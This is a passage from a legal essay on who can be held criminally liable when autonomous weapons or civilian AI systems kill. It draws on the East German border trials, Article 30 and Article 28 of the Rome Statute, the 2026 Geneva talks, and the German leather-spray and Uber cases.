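Matthias's argument is strongest on foreseeability. Kessler and Streletz had attended the defence ministry meeting that discussed the SM-70's animal trials, and everyone knew what would trigger the device. Nobody can predict a particular action of a learning machine in the same way. But none of the seven deaths in the leaders' case was predictable in the sense that Matthias demands of a lift manufacturer either. The BGH held in 1994 that the leaders did not need to know the victim, the place or the time, only that fugitives could die because of what they had set in motion.

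Under the ruling, a person can be guilty without knowing who a device will kill or when, but he must know what the device does. The ruling therefore covers a learning machine with a known tendency to shoot the wrong people, but not one that does a new kind of thing. Matthias gives the example of a robot dog that learns galloping saves battery power and, while galloping, knocks over a child. If the owner had no reason to expect galloping, he did not foresee the danger, so the ruling does not cover his case.

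Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, concludes that a defendant who uses a learning system to commit a crime deliberately must foresee only the essential course of events. Most people know that a kettle boils water without knowing exactly how it works. The BGH reasoned similarly in 1996 when it considered a death from a badly aimed bullet only slightly different from the one the regimental commander had wanted. On this approach, the inner workings of a neural network matter much less than they do in the philosophical debate.

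The largest difference between the SM-70 and an AI sentry built to stop armed attackers is whom each is meant to stop. The SM-70 worked as planned when a fugitive strained the wire, and erred when deer or birds set it off. The Council had approved it to stop exactly the kind of people it killed. If the sentry shoots a farmer, that is an error, and its owner can say he did not want the farmer shot. This difference has little to do with learning, since a simple motion sensor wired to a gun would raise the same question if it were also meant for armed attackers.

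The closest case from the border trials involves two men who wandered into a minefield from the West. They were not the people the mines were meant to stop, but the BGH still treated Captain M. as responsible for maiming them. He knew that a mine injures anyone who steps on it. The owner of a sentry that can tell a rifle from a spade has a stronger defence, because he relied on its ability to distinguish between targets. The strength of that defence depends on how well the sentry distinguishes and what he knew about that.

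Greipl considers a different case in which the wrong person dies. A soldier sends a learning weapon to kill one wounded enemy, and it kills another. English and Italian law would transfer his intent to the person who died. The prevailing view in Germany is that he is guilty of attempting to kill the first and negligently killing the second. The German rule can help only a user who had picked out a victim, not someone who sets a device for whoever comes along.

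### Ten wrongful shots a year

An invented example, not based on any real system, helps show how error rates affect intent. An armed sentry guarding a depot handles 2,000 alarms a year, and in 0.5% of them it fires at a person who threatens nobody. The expected number of wrongful firings is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 a year. If the alarms are independent, the chance of a year without any is 0.995^2,000, or about 0.004%.

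| Time in use | Alarms | Wrongful firings expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| One day | about 5.5 | 0.03 | 2.7% |
| One month | about 167 | 0.8 | 57% |
| One year | 2,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

An officer who knows these figures and orders the sentry into use for a year knows that it will shoot harmless people, even though he does not want it to. German law treats a person who knows that a result is practically certain as intending it, however much he regrets it, and this is a stronger form of intent than conditional intent. If half the shots kill, the chance of a year without a wrongful death is about 0.7%. Even a court that hesitated to call this practical certainty would find it hard to deny that he foresaw deaths and accepted them.

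The officer's lawyer would point to the top row of the table, where the chance of a wrongful shot at each alarm is tiny. In the Gueffroy case, the BGH inferred acceptance from danger alone only if the danger was extreme. This argument could help a soldier who switches the sentry on for one day. He faces a 2.7% risk and may honestly trust that nothing will happen, which would make him negligent at most. The argument is much weaker for the officer, because his order covers the whole year. The courts judged the Council members on what their resolutions did along the whole border over the years, not on the risk at one stretch of it. So the people who decide on the widest use have the most reason to be certain that deaths will follow, although they are furthest from any of them.

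This reasoning seems to go too far, because it would also cover car makers, who know that some of their cars will kill people but are not charged with intentional homicide. German lawyers explain this with the idea of permitted risk. Society allows road traffic despite the deaths, provided people follow the rules. Statistical knowledge that people will die can therefore support a charge of intentional homicide only when the activity is unlawful or goes beyond what the rules allow. In peacetime it is hard to imagine a state lawfully permitting an automatic depot guard that shoots ten harmless people a year.

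The officer might reply that the engineers designed the sentry to spare people, since it fires only when it detects a weapon, and that he sincerely hopes it will never make a mistake. This hope does not help him much when he knows that the error rate is 0.5%. The Council members would also have been content if nobody had died. If his hope had some basis, it would count as trust, and he would have acted negligently rather than intentionally. If better sensors cut the error rate a thousandfold, to 0.0005%, he could expect one wrongful firing in a hundred years, or about a 1% chance in any given year, and a court could well believe that he trusted in a good outcome. A less lethal filling of the kind Kessler asked about in 1971 would also help him, because he might then intend an injury but not a death.

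If nobody has measured the error rate, the officer knows only that an armed machine can make mistakes. That may be enough to establish intent, since German courts can treat indifference to a death as accepting it. But an officer who believed the seller's assurances would probably be guilty of negligence at most, and prosecutors would have no report on wounded animals to use against him. Unfortunately, this gives officers a reason not to order tests, which could produce evidence against them. Legislators could weaken that incentive by punishing the deployment of an untested weapon even if it harms nobody, much as Parliament punished the setting of spring guns in 1827.

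If the machine keeps learning, its known error rate may go out of date. A sentry that wrongly fired in 0.5% of alarms in January may do so in 0.1% or 5% by June. The errors may not be independent either. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, cites a warning by the weapons analyst Paul Scharre that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in all identical ones. Suppose the sentry makes all its mistakes in unusual weather that comes in one year out of five, and then wrongly fires 50 times. The average is still ten a year, but the chance of a year without a wrongful firing is now 80%. An officer who knew this could no longer be certain that anyone would come to harm, though he could still accept that someone might. That difference would mostly affect his sentence in a German court, but it could determine the verdict in The Hague.

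### Article 30 and the dispute over recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless the treaty provides otherwise. He intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers dispute whether those words include conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) or the related common-law concept of recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

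The court has ruled both ways. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its pre-trial judges held that a suspect only had to see the risk and accept the outcome. In 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, they required virtual certainty, and that became the court's leading view. The judges who tried Katanga in 2014 wrote that the accused must find it nearly impossible to imagine the consequence not occurring. Greipl reports that most commentators agree with the strict reading, but that a minority view, found in the textbook founded by the Italian judge Antonio Cassese, is that some forms of conscious risk-taking are enough.

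Many writers treat Article 30 as the main reason autonomous weapons will leave a gap in international law. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, calls its threshold increasingly misaligned with the complexity of autonomous operations. That is right about a single attack with an unpredictable weapon, but less obviously right about a long deployment. The officer whose sentry makes independent errors at a known rate could be 99.996% sure of at least one wrongful firing, which would meet even the strict standard. The officer whose sentry fails one year in five would fall far short of that standard. The gap therefore depends partly on how long the weapon is in use and how well its user understands its errors, as well as on whether it learns.

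Virtual certainty that civilians will be hit may still not be enough for a conviction, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires someone to direct an attack against them intentionally. Gaeta sets out two approaches. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, required intent for the attack itself but seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the targets were civilians. The International Criminal Court's definitions require intent on both points. On Gaeta's reading, if someone launches an indiscriminate attack without intending to hit civilians, that court can therefore convict them only if the expected civilian losses were disproportionate to the military advantage and the armed conflict was international. The depot officer could well be guilty under the approach in *Galić* but not guilty at the International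 Criminal Court.

Lowering the threshold would not solve everything. Bo's earlier article, *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), examines whether lower forms of intent could cover indiscriminate attacks carried out with partly autonomous weapons or AI support. According to a summary by the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, the article finds that even conditional intent would often be insufficient when people and machines work together, because the machine changes what the person is aware of. An operator who approves a target on a screen may have no concrete idea that it could be a civilian, which puts him in a very different position from someone who has read a test report and decided on a year's deployment.

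Greipl still favours including conditional intent, because it would stop users from avoiding liability by citing a system's unpredictability. The strongest illustration is a soldier who wants to kill a wounded enemy and chooses an unreliable learning weapon to do it. Most scholars would convict him because killing was his purpose. But a few read Article 30 as also requiring knowledge of the outcome, and on that reading he could avoid conviction because his weapon was unreliable. That result is unattractive and a good reason to reject the reading. The objection to Greipl's broader proposal is that the lower standard would apply to everyone the court tries, whether or not a machine was involved.

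Bo expects the law to move towards risk-based standards anyway, and towards liability for failing to supervise. Courts have had no chance to confirm this. When Bo wrote in May 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

### A tool, or something the user acts through?

If a machine is a tool, its user commits the crime directly, as Captain M. did when he laid his mines and Ceballos did when he wired a pistol to his garage door. Gaeta argues that this also holds for weapons that learn. Whoever uses such a weapon in an attack performs the act, although an algorithm finds, selects and strikes the target, and even if it strikes something the user did not intend. Whether the user is guilty then depends on his state of mind.

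By contrast, the Israeli lawyer Gabriel Hallevy argues that a machine can itself perform a criminal act, because an act is just a physical movement, whether or not anyone wills it. On that definition, even a remote-controlled arm acts. Gaeta replies that criminal law centres on human will and that, in practice, courts focus on the user's responsibility. A Californian court, for example, convicted the driver of a Tesla that ran a red light on Autopilot in 2019 and killed two people, because the driver still had to watch the road.

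Zamani describes a proposal, which he attributes to Gaeta, to extend indirect perpetration to machines by treating them as "unwitting intermediaries". A person would be liable if he had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely outcome. The comparison with human intermediaries is useful in one respect, because it shows that an intermediary's unpredictability has never been a complete excuse. Someone who acts through a deceived or mentally ill person is a perpetrator however unreliable that intermediary is.

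But the law does not need the extension, and it would create new problems. The Rome Statute refers to committing a crime through another person, and a machine is not a person. Greipl notes that Article 22 obliges the court to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in the accused's favour. Article 103 of the Basic Law similarly forbids German courts to extend criminal liability by analogy. Treating the machine as an intermediary would also not fill any gap in the user's state of mind, since he would still have to foresee the outcome. The simpler view, that the user acts with a tool, would hold the same people liable without extending the wording of the law. The leaders above him would still act through human subordinates, so the 1994 test could apply to them as it did to the Council, provided that the officers deployed the machines as reliably as the border troops mounted the SM-70.

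The tool view is hard to apply to a machine that has no user. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people can treat a machine as an instrument only while someone operates it, and that many AI agents may soon run without any responsible person behind them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that the agent itself cannot be guilty because it lacks legal personality, and that its users and developers each have only partial control over it.

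A person who starts a machine can still be criminally responsible for what it does unattended. Captain M. was held responsible for injuries that his minefields caused long after he had left them, but he knew what a mine does. Someone who releases a general-purpose AI agent may know only that it could do many things, a few of them dangerous. If one of those things kills someone, prosecutors will struggle to prove that he foresaw and accepted that kind of death, and the remaining question will usually be whether he was negligent.

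## Can a commander answer for a machine as for a subordinate?

Under the military law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for crimes his troops commit if he could have prevented or punished them and did not, even if he neither ordered the crimes nor took part in them. Lawyers looking for someone to hold responsible for an autonomous weapon often start with this doctrine because it can apply to commanders who knew less than criminal law usually requires. According to Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), the clear chain of command can give victims of conventional warfare a remedy, but there is a legal void where armies use AI.

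### What the doctrine requires

The modern rules are in two treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war. Its Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches by their own troops and by "other persons under their control", and to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve his superiors if they failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it when they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen.

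Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this a basis for conviction at the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction as a result of his failure to control them properly. They must also prove that he knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known, and that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress them or to refer the matter to the authorities for prosecution. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, such as ministers, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

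"Effective control" means a real ability to prevent or punish. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed this test in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. A general whose troops ignore him may lack that ability, and a man without formal rank may have it.

How much prosecutors have to prove against a commander has changed a great deal. General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of the Japanese army in the Philippines in October 1944, days before the American landings. Japanese troops then killed tens of thousands of civilians and prisoners. American prosecutors charged Yamashita with failing to control his men, but did not allege that he had ordered the killings. He said he had not known of them. The American advance had wrecked his communications, and many of the worst massacres took place in Manila, where naval troops stayed and fought despite his order to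 withdraw.

A military commission of five American generals, none of them a lawyer, sentenced Yamashita to death on 7 December 1945. It cited how widespread his troops' atrocities were, but did not make clear whether it inferred that he knew of them or considered his knowledge unnecessary for guilt. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand by six votes to two, holding that the law of war obliges a commander to take the measures within his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the Americans had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and were now condemning him for having lost it.

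In October 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba sent about 1,500 of his fighters into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a rebellion, while he stayed mostly in Congo. His men murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 trial judges at the International Criminal Court found that he had known about the crimes and sentenced him to 18 years. He was the first person the court convicted under Article 28.

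On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority, which included Van den Wyngaert, thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate his troops in a foreign country. It also held that a commander need not take every measure that looks possible in hindsight. He may choose the one that disrupts his operations least, provided he can reasonably expect it to work, and a court that convicts him must identify the specific measures he should have taken. Bemba had set up inquiries and put a few soldiers on trial for looting, and the majority thought the trial judges had been wrong to discount these steps on the ground that he also wanted to protect his movement's reputation.

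Yamashita was executed for crimes that nobody proved he had known about. Bemba was acquitted on appeal in 2018, although the trial judges had found that he knew of his troops' crimes. A commander on trial today would expect to benefit from the stricter approach taken in Bemba's appeal.

### Putting a weapon in the subordinate's place

Parts of the doctrine of command responsibility fit a machine well. A commander may control an autonomous weapon better than he controls soldiers, because he can decide where and for how long it operates, and it will not desert or lie about what it did. He may also know more about it. The officer in charge of the invented depot sentry has a measured error rate for it, which no commander has for a platoon.

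A commander can easily meet the duty to prevent crimes by limiting the weapon's area or withdrawing it from service. But he cannot punish a machine because, as Sparrow argued, it cannot suffer in the way punishment requires. He could report the fault and have engineers correct it, but that only prevents the next wrongful strike. A commander who learns that his soldiers have murdered prisoners becomes liable for those murders if he lets them go unpunished. He could not become liable in this way for a machine's first wrongful strike, whatever he did or failed to do afterwards.

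The hardest requirement to meet is that a subordinate has committed a crime. War crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. Solicitors Journal's *Exterminate, exterminate* likewise points out that a machine's data processing lacks intention. A wrongful strike by a machine may therefore be a disaster without being a crime for which a superior could share responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), on the lack of accountability for "killer robots", treats the existence of a crime as a separate issue within command responsibility.

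The Yugoslavia tribunal applied this requirement strictly in the case of Naser Orić, the Bosnian commander at Srebrenica. In 2006 its trial judges convicted him of failing to prevent the abuse of Serb prisoners. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2008, partly because the trial judges had identified only one culpable subordinate and had not established that this man was criminally responsible. By the same reasoning, a court cannot convict a commander as the superior of a machine, because a machine is incapable of guilt.

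The doctrine still applies when a person uses a machine to commit a crime. If a lieutenant sends drones to hunt civilians, and his captain knows and does nothing, the captain is liable just as he would be if the lieutenant had used rifles. The gap arises when a machine causes harm that no human subordinate intended.

### Proposals to extend it

One response is to treat the weapon as if it were a subordinate. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed in 2017 that commanders should owe a duty of "dynamic diligence". They would have to keep reviewing what the machine had learned, adjust how people work with it, and limit its time and area of operation as conditions changed. A commander who neglected this duty would be responsible for the unlawful harm that followed. The standard suits systems that keep learning after their final test.

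*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems) moves further from criminal law. It finds the existing forms of accountability too limited and proposes "imputed accountability", a way of identifying who ought to answer for actions those forms don't cover. This could work for compensation or for ending a career, but as a basis for prison it has the same weakness as a minister's advance promise to accept blame.

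The main objection to Margulies's approach is that, when a weapon malfunctions, it would require the court to convict a careless officer of a murder that nobody committed. Article 28 convicts a commander of the underlying crime, which may be murder, even if he was only careless. This is harsh, but it assumes that a subordinate committed the crime. An artillery officer who negligently fired a defective shell would face nothing comparable at the International Criminal Court.

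Supporters can reply that an officer should owe more care for a machine than for a soldier. A soldier has a duty to refuse an obviously criminal order, so the law can rely on his conscience as well as the officer's. An officer who sends out a machine, which has no such duty, has replaced the soldier's judgment with his own. This is a good argument for a strict duty to supervise autonomous weapons, but not for calling every breach of that duty murder.

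If a superior knowingly lets a subordinate commit an international crime, Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, in force since 2002, punishes him as if he had committed it himself. A military commander who fails to supervise a subordinate properly commits a lesser offence if he could have foreseen and prevented the subordinate's crime. The maximum sentence is five years if the neglect was deliberate and three if it was careless. This offence requires a crime by a subordinate, but a parliament could write a parallel one that instead required a death caused by a weapon the commander had failed to supervise. The bans on extending offences by analogy prevent judges from making that change themselves.

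### Charging the decision to deploy

Prosecutors can avoid this difficulty by charging the commander with his own act. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military and to choose means that minimize civilian harm. If a commander deploys a weapon that he knows cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, the case against him does not require a guilty subordinate or the punishment of a machine. But the prosecution must then prove his own intent and knowledge, not merely that he should have known. This raises the dispute over Article 30 of the Rome Statute.

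In the border cases, the German courts convicted Kessler, Streletz and Albrecht as perpetrators and did not use command responsibility. The prosecutors had charged ordinary homicide, and that doctrine belongs to the law on international crimes. It would also have fitted the facts badly, because it is meant for superiors whose troops break the rules, and the soldiers who mounted the SM-70s were following the rules. Convicting the Council's members of failing to restrain these soldiers would have treated the people who made the policy as if they had only supervised it badly.

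The retrial of the Politburo members for failing to act comes closest to command responsibility. But their duty to act rested partly on their responsibility for a source of danger, a rule that German courts also apply to the owners of dangerous dogs and unsafe buildings. Because a source of danger need not have a guilty mind, a German court could hold that an officer had a duty to restrain an autonomous weapon without treating the weapon as his subordinate. It could then ask whether he had breached that duty intentionally or negligently.

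Unlike German law, the Rome Statute has no general article on omissions. Its drafters considered one and left it out, so Article 28 is the main provision under which the International Criminal Court can convict someone for inaction. That makes the poor fit between command responsibility and machines a bigger problem for the court than for German courts.

### A human who approves each strike

Governments often respond to worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will stay in control. This can make these weapons safer, but how it affects the commander's liability depends on what that person can actually do.

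Suppose the depot sentry, which wrongly decides to fire in ten of its 2,000 alarms a year, needs an operator's approval before each shot. An operator who stops nine out of ten wrongful shots cuts the expected number to one a year, although there is still a 63% chance of at least one. An operator who approves almost everything and stops only one in ten leaves an expected nine a year, and a year without a wrongful shot remains practically impossible. A commander who knows his operator works this way is in almost the same position as before. The refusal rate would be useful evidence at a trial, much as the reports of dead fugitives were in the case against the Council.

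Adding an operator gives the commander a human subordinate for the purposes of Article 28, but the commander is liable under it only if the operator commits a crime. An operator who deliberately approves an attack on civilians commits one, but an operator who has 20 seconds per target, as Bo's source described for Lavender, and honestly believes what is on the screen normally does not. The commander who allowed so little time may be far more to blame, but he is not liable under Article 28 if the operator committed no crime.

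Indirect perpetration does not have this gap. When the BGH convicted the regimental commander in 1996, it did not matter whether the soldier who might have fired the fatal bullet was guilty. The Rome Statute also covers crimes committed through another person who is not criminally responsible, and a strike approved by an operator involves another person, unlike a strike by a machine acting alone. A commander who knows that his operators approve strikes blindly, and intends the strikes to go ahead on that basis, could be acting through them. Prosecutors would still have to meet the strict standard of intent.

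The operator has more reason to worry about being blamed. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Investigators can easily find out who pressed the button, but have more trouble finding out who set the pace of work or decided what the screen would show.

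The downing of a British Tornado in March 2003 shows that a human decision may add little to a machine's. An American Patriot battery shot the aircraft down as it returned to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both men on board. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The crew could have refused to fire, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

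Blame should move to the operator to the extent that he has the time, information and authority to say no. If he has all three and approves an obviously unlawful strike, he deserves the blame, though his commander may deserve some too. An operator who lacks any of them is in roughly the same position as the officers at the fence. In 1993 the Berlin court gave too much weight to those officers' ability to switch the devices off.

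A switch can also increase a commander's liability. Article 57 requires him to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. He may be unable to do this without a switch, but if he has one, he has no excuse for leaving the weapon on after reports of wrongful shootings arrive. This matters most when the mistakes are spread over time. An officer whose automated sentry shoots the wrong person about once a month has weeks to react after the first death, whereas one whose drones make 50 mistakes in a minute would learn of them all at once.

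### The text agreed in Geneva

The negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty's protocol on mines and booby-traps was about to bind East Germany when Honecker announced the end of the SM-70. In 2023 the member states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an agreement, without deciding what legal form it should take. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years.

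The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a detailed draft of the group's work. According to its section on accountability, people and states remain responsible throughout a weapon's life because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. States must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should provide training, instructions and interfaces that personnel can understand, and they must have internal procedures for investigating incidents. The draft creates no new offence and does not change the test for convicting a commander.

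The draft's provisions on human control, which call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", would help prosecutors more, at least indirectly. To achieve such control, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the operation, without human intervention, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can destroy or disable itself. An officer who ignored such limits would find it harder to say that he had trusted in a good outcome.

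*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the pro-ban campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the accountability section but insisted that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the removal of an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. The requirement matters in court because an officer can hardly be blamed for effects that nobody could have explained to him. The draft that the group discussed in the summer included a version of it again.

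The final bargaining took place in early September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records that in den Bosch removed a paragraph on manufacturing and similar matters, and that Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted its removal. He also softened the last two paragraphs of the elements to reflect states' differing obligations, and shortened one of them so that it would not interfere in internal matters. The shortened paragraph was probably the one on investigating incidents, which came last in the December draft. According to a United Nations transcript, a change to another passage distinguished the personnel who control a weapon from the wider chain of command. That distinction could help a court decide whether the operator or the commander was at fault.

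The group's report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal effect without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors and computers, the parts that make up "the weapon" may change from one attack to the next. This would complicate a trial, because the court would have to work out which officer had commanded which part.

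Despite the consensus, states disagreed about what the wording requires. Türkiye, for example, said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September.

### The Red Cross and the main powers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the summer draft good enough to start negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

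The ICRC also proposed banning any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same words to define those mines, and they also describe the SM-70. The ICRC warned that states might use such weapons for law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The East German border was such a case, because the people the SM-70 killed were civilians in peacetime. The definition in the September report might not cover the SM-70, since a tripwire does not identify or select anybody.

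At a preparatory meeting a week after the group adopted its report, states said what they wanted next. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how to exercise human control. China hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain wanted to preserve the consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States had told the group on 3 September that the text must state existing law accurately. In March, ThePrint had reported that the United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient, while other states saw accountability gaps in it.

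By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

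The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported that month. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

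For commanders, whether a text on autonomous weapons is legally binding matters more than its wording on accountability. The convention's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, obliges its members to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules during an armed conflict. Unlike a declaration, a binding protocol on autonomous weapons could impose the same duty. States have also made breaches of some of the convention's bans war crimes at the International Criminal Court. In December 2017 they added the use of blinding lasers and of weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, for countries that accept the change. Belgium had also proposed adding anti-personnel mines, but the other states did not agree.

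## When can the developers of a civilian AI system be convicted?

The technicians who worked on the SM-70 knew that it was meant to hit people, but the developers of a driving system or a chatbot do not want it to hurt anyone. Prosecutors will therefore rarely be able to prove that the developers intended a death, and will usually have to rely on negligence or recklessness.

### What prosecutors have to prove

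In Germany, negligent killing carries a fine or up to five years in prison. To convict, a court must find that the defendant breached a duty of care, could have foreseen a death of that general kind, and caused the death through that breach. The court also asks whether proper care would have saved the victim, so a developer who skipped a test is not guilty of the death if the test would have found nothing.

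Many American states have separate offences for reckless and criminally negligent killing. A person is reckless if he sees a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, and criminally negligent if he fails to see such a risk when he should have. Under the Model Penal Code, both require a gross departure from ordinary standards, so a programming mistake that would make a company liable for damages in a civil court is usually not a crime.

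Developers of driving software have a weak defence if they argue that a system trained on data is unpredictable, since they can foresee that it may hit a pedestrian. The defence is much stronger if a system does something of a new kind, like the galloping robot dog in Matthias's example.

English law may also treat a developer who never ran a safety test more leniently than one who ran it and ignored the result. Honey Rose, an optometrist, failed to examine images of the back of a boy's eyes, which showed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. A jury convicted her of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2017. The judges held that the risk of death must have been serious and obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined the images. German courts would probably be stricter with such a developer, because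 they ask what a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen.

Causing a foreseeable death is not always negligent, because the idea of permitted risk applies to developers too. In 2012 a man had a stroke at the wheel near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria. His car's lane-keeping system held it on the road until it reached a town, where the car killed a woman and her child. Without the system the car would probably have left the road earlier. Nobody from the manufacturer stood trial, and it is hard to see what the manufacturer did wrong, since such systems prevent many accidents and this one worked as promised.

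Convicting anyone is also harder when many people share the work. One team collects the data, another trains the model, a third tests it, a manager sets the release date and a customer connects it to a machine. German law allows people who divide up work to rely on each other unless they have reason for doubt. A death can therefore result from several decisions that were each defensible, in which case no one is guilty.

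The closest German parallel to a developer's trial followed a train crash. In June 1998 a wheel on a high-speed train broke near Eschede, and 101 people died. Prosecutors charged three engineers who had worked on the wheel or its approval. Experts disagreed about whether the engineers could have foreseen the fracture, and in 2003 the court ended the trial without a verdict in return for €10,000 from each man.

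### The leather spray

Prosecutors have a better chance of a conviction if a company keeps selling a product after the first injuries. In late autumn 1980 a German manufacturer began to receive reports that customers had fallen ill after using its leather sprays. According to Kirsch's lecture notes *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht* (2010), the company changed the recipe early in 1981 and briefly stopped production and sales in April. At a special meeting on 12 May, the chief chemist told the managers that tests had found nothing toxic. They decided to keep selling the sprays and recall them only if further tests proved a defect. Dozens more people fell ill, some with fluid in their lungs, before the recall in September 1983.

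On 6 July 1990 the BGH largely upheld the managers' convictions. The courts treated the injuries before the meeting as negligent and those after it as intentional, since by then the managers knew what might happen and accepted it. This should worry AI companies, because a mistake can become an intentional crime once managers know their product might injure people and accept that risk, even if they don't want to hurt anyone.

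The managers breached a duty that arose because they had put a dangerous product on the market. According to headnotes on JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, a manufacturer or distributor in that position must prevent harm, including by recalling goods already sold. Scholars objected that the managers had not been careless when they first sold the sprays, and that normally only a wrongful act creates such a duty. The BGH thought it was enough that the law disapproved of the danger itself. On that view, a developer who released a system with proper care can still become criminally liable later by leaving it in use.

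The headnotes to the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), a case about shoe-care spray, add that managers who unanimously decide against a necessary recall are jointly responsible for the injuries that follow. Each is liable even if the others would have outvoted him. The BGH cited this judgment when it convicted the National Defence Council's members in 1994, and in 2002 it applied the same reasoning about votes to members of the Politburo. The rule could apply just as easily to the board of an AI company.

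Its treatment of causation matters even more for systems that learn. Nobody identified the ingredient that made people ill, but the BGH held that this was unnecessary as long as the trial court had ruled out other causes. By the same reasoning, a court would have to establish that a driving system caused a crash, but not why its numerical weights produced the manoeuvre. This answers part of Bo's warning about systems that nobody can explain, but it does not help to convict an individual engineer over one update among hundreds.

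Winfried Hassemer, a criminal law scholar, objected that a court cannot rule out every other cause if it does not know how the suspected one works. The criticism has some force, and later courts found such cases difficult. In a case about wood preservatives, a regional court convicted managers, including a technical managing director, of negligently injuring people and releasing poisons, and gave them suspended sentences of one year, according to HRR-Strafrecht, an online law journal. The BGH set the convictions aside in 1995 and ordered a new trial, which ended the following year with payments and no verdict.

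### Uber's safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the software failed. According to The Star's *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023), the police found that she had repeatedly looked down, and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

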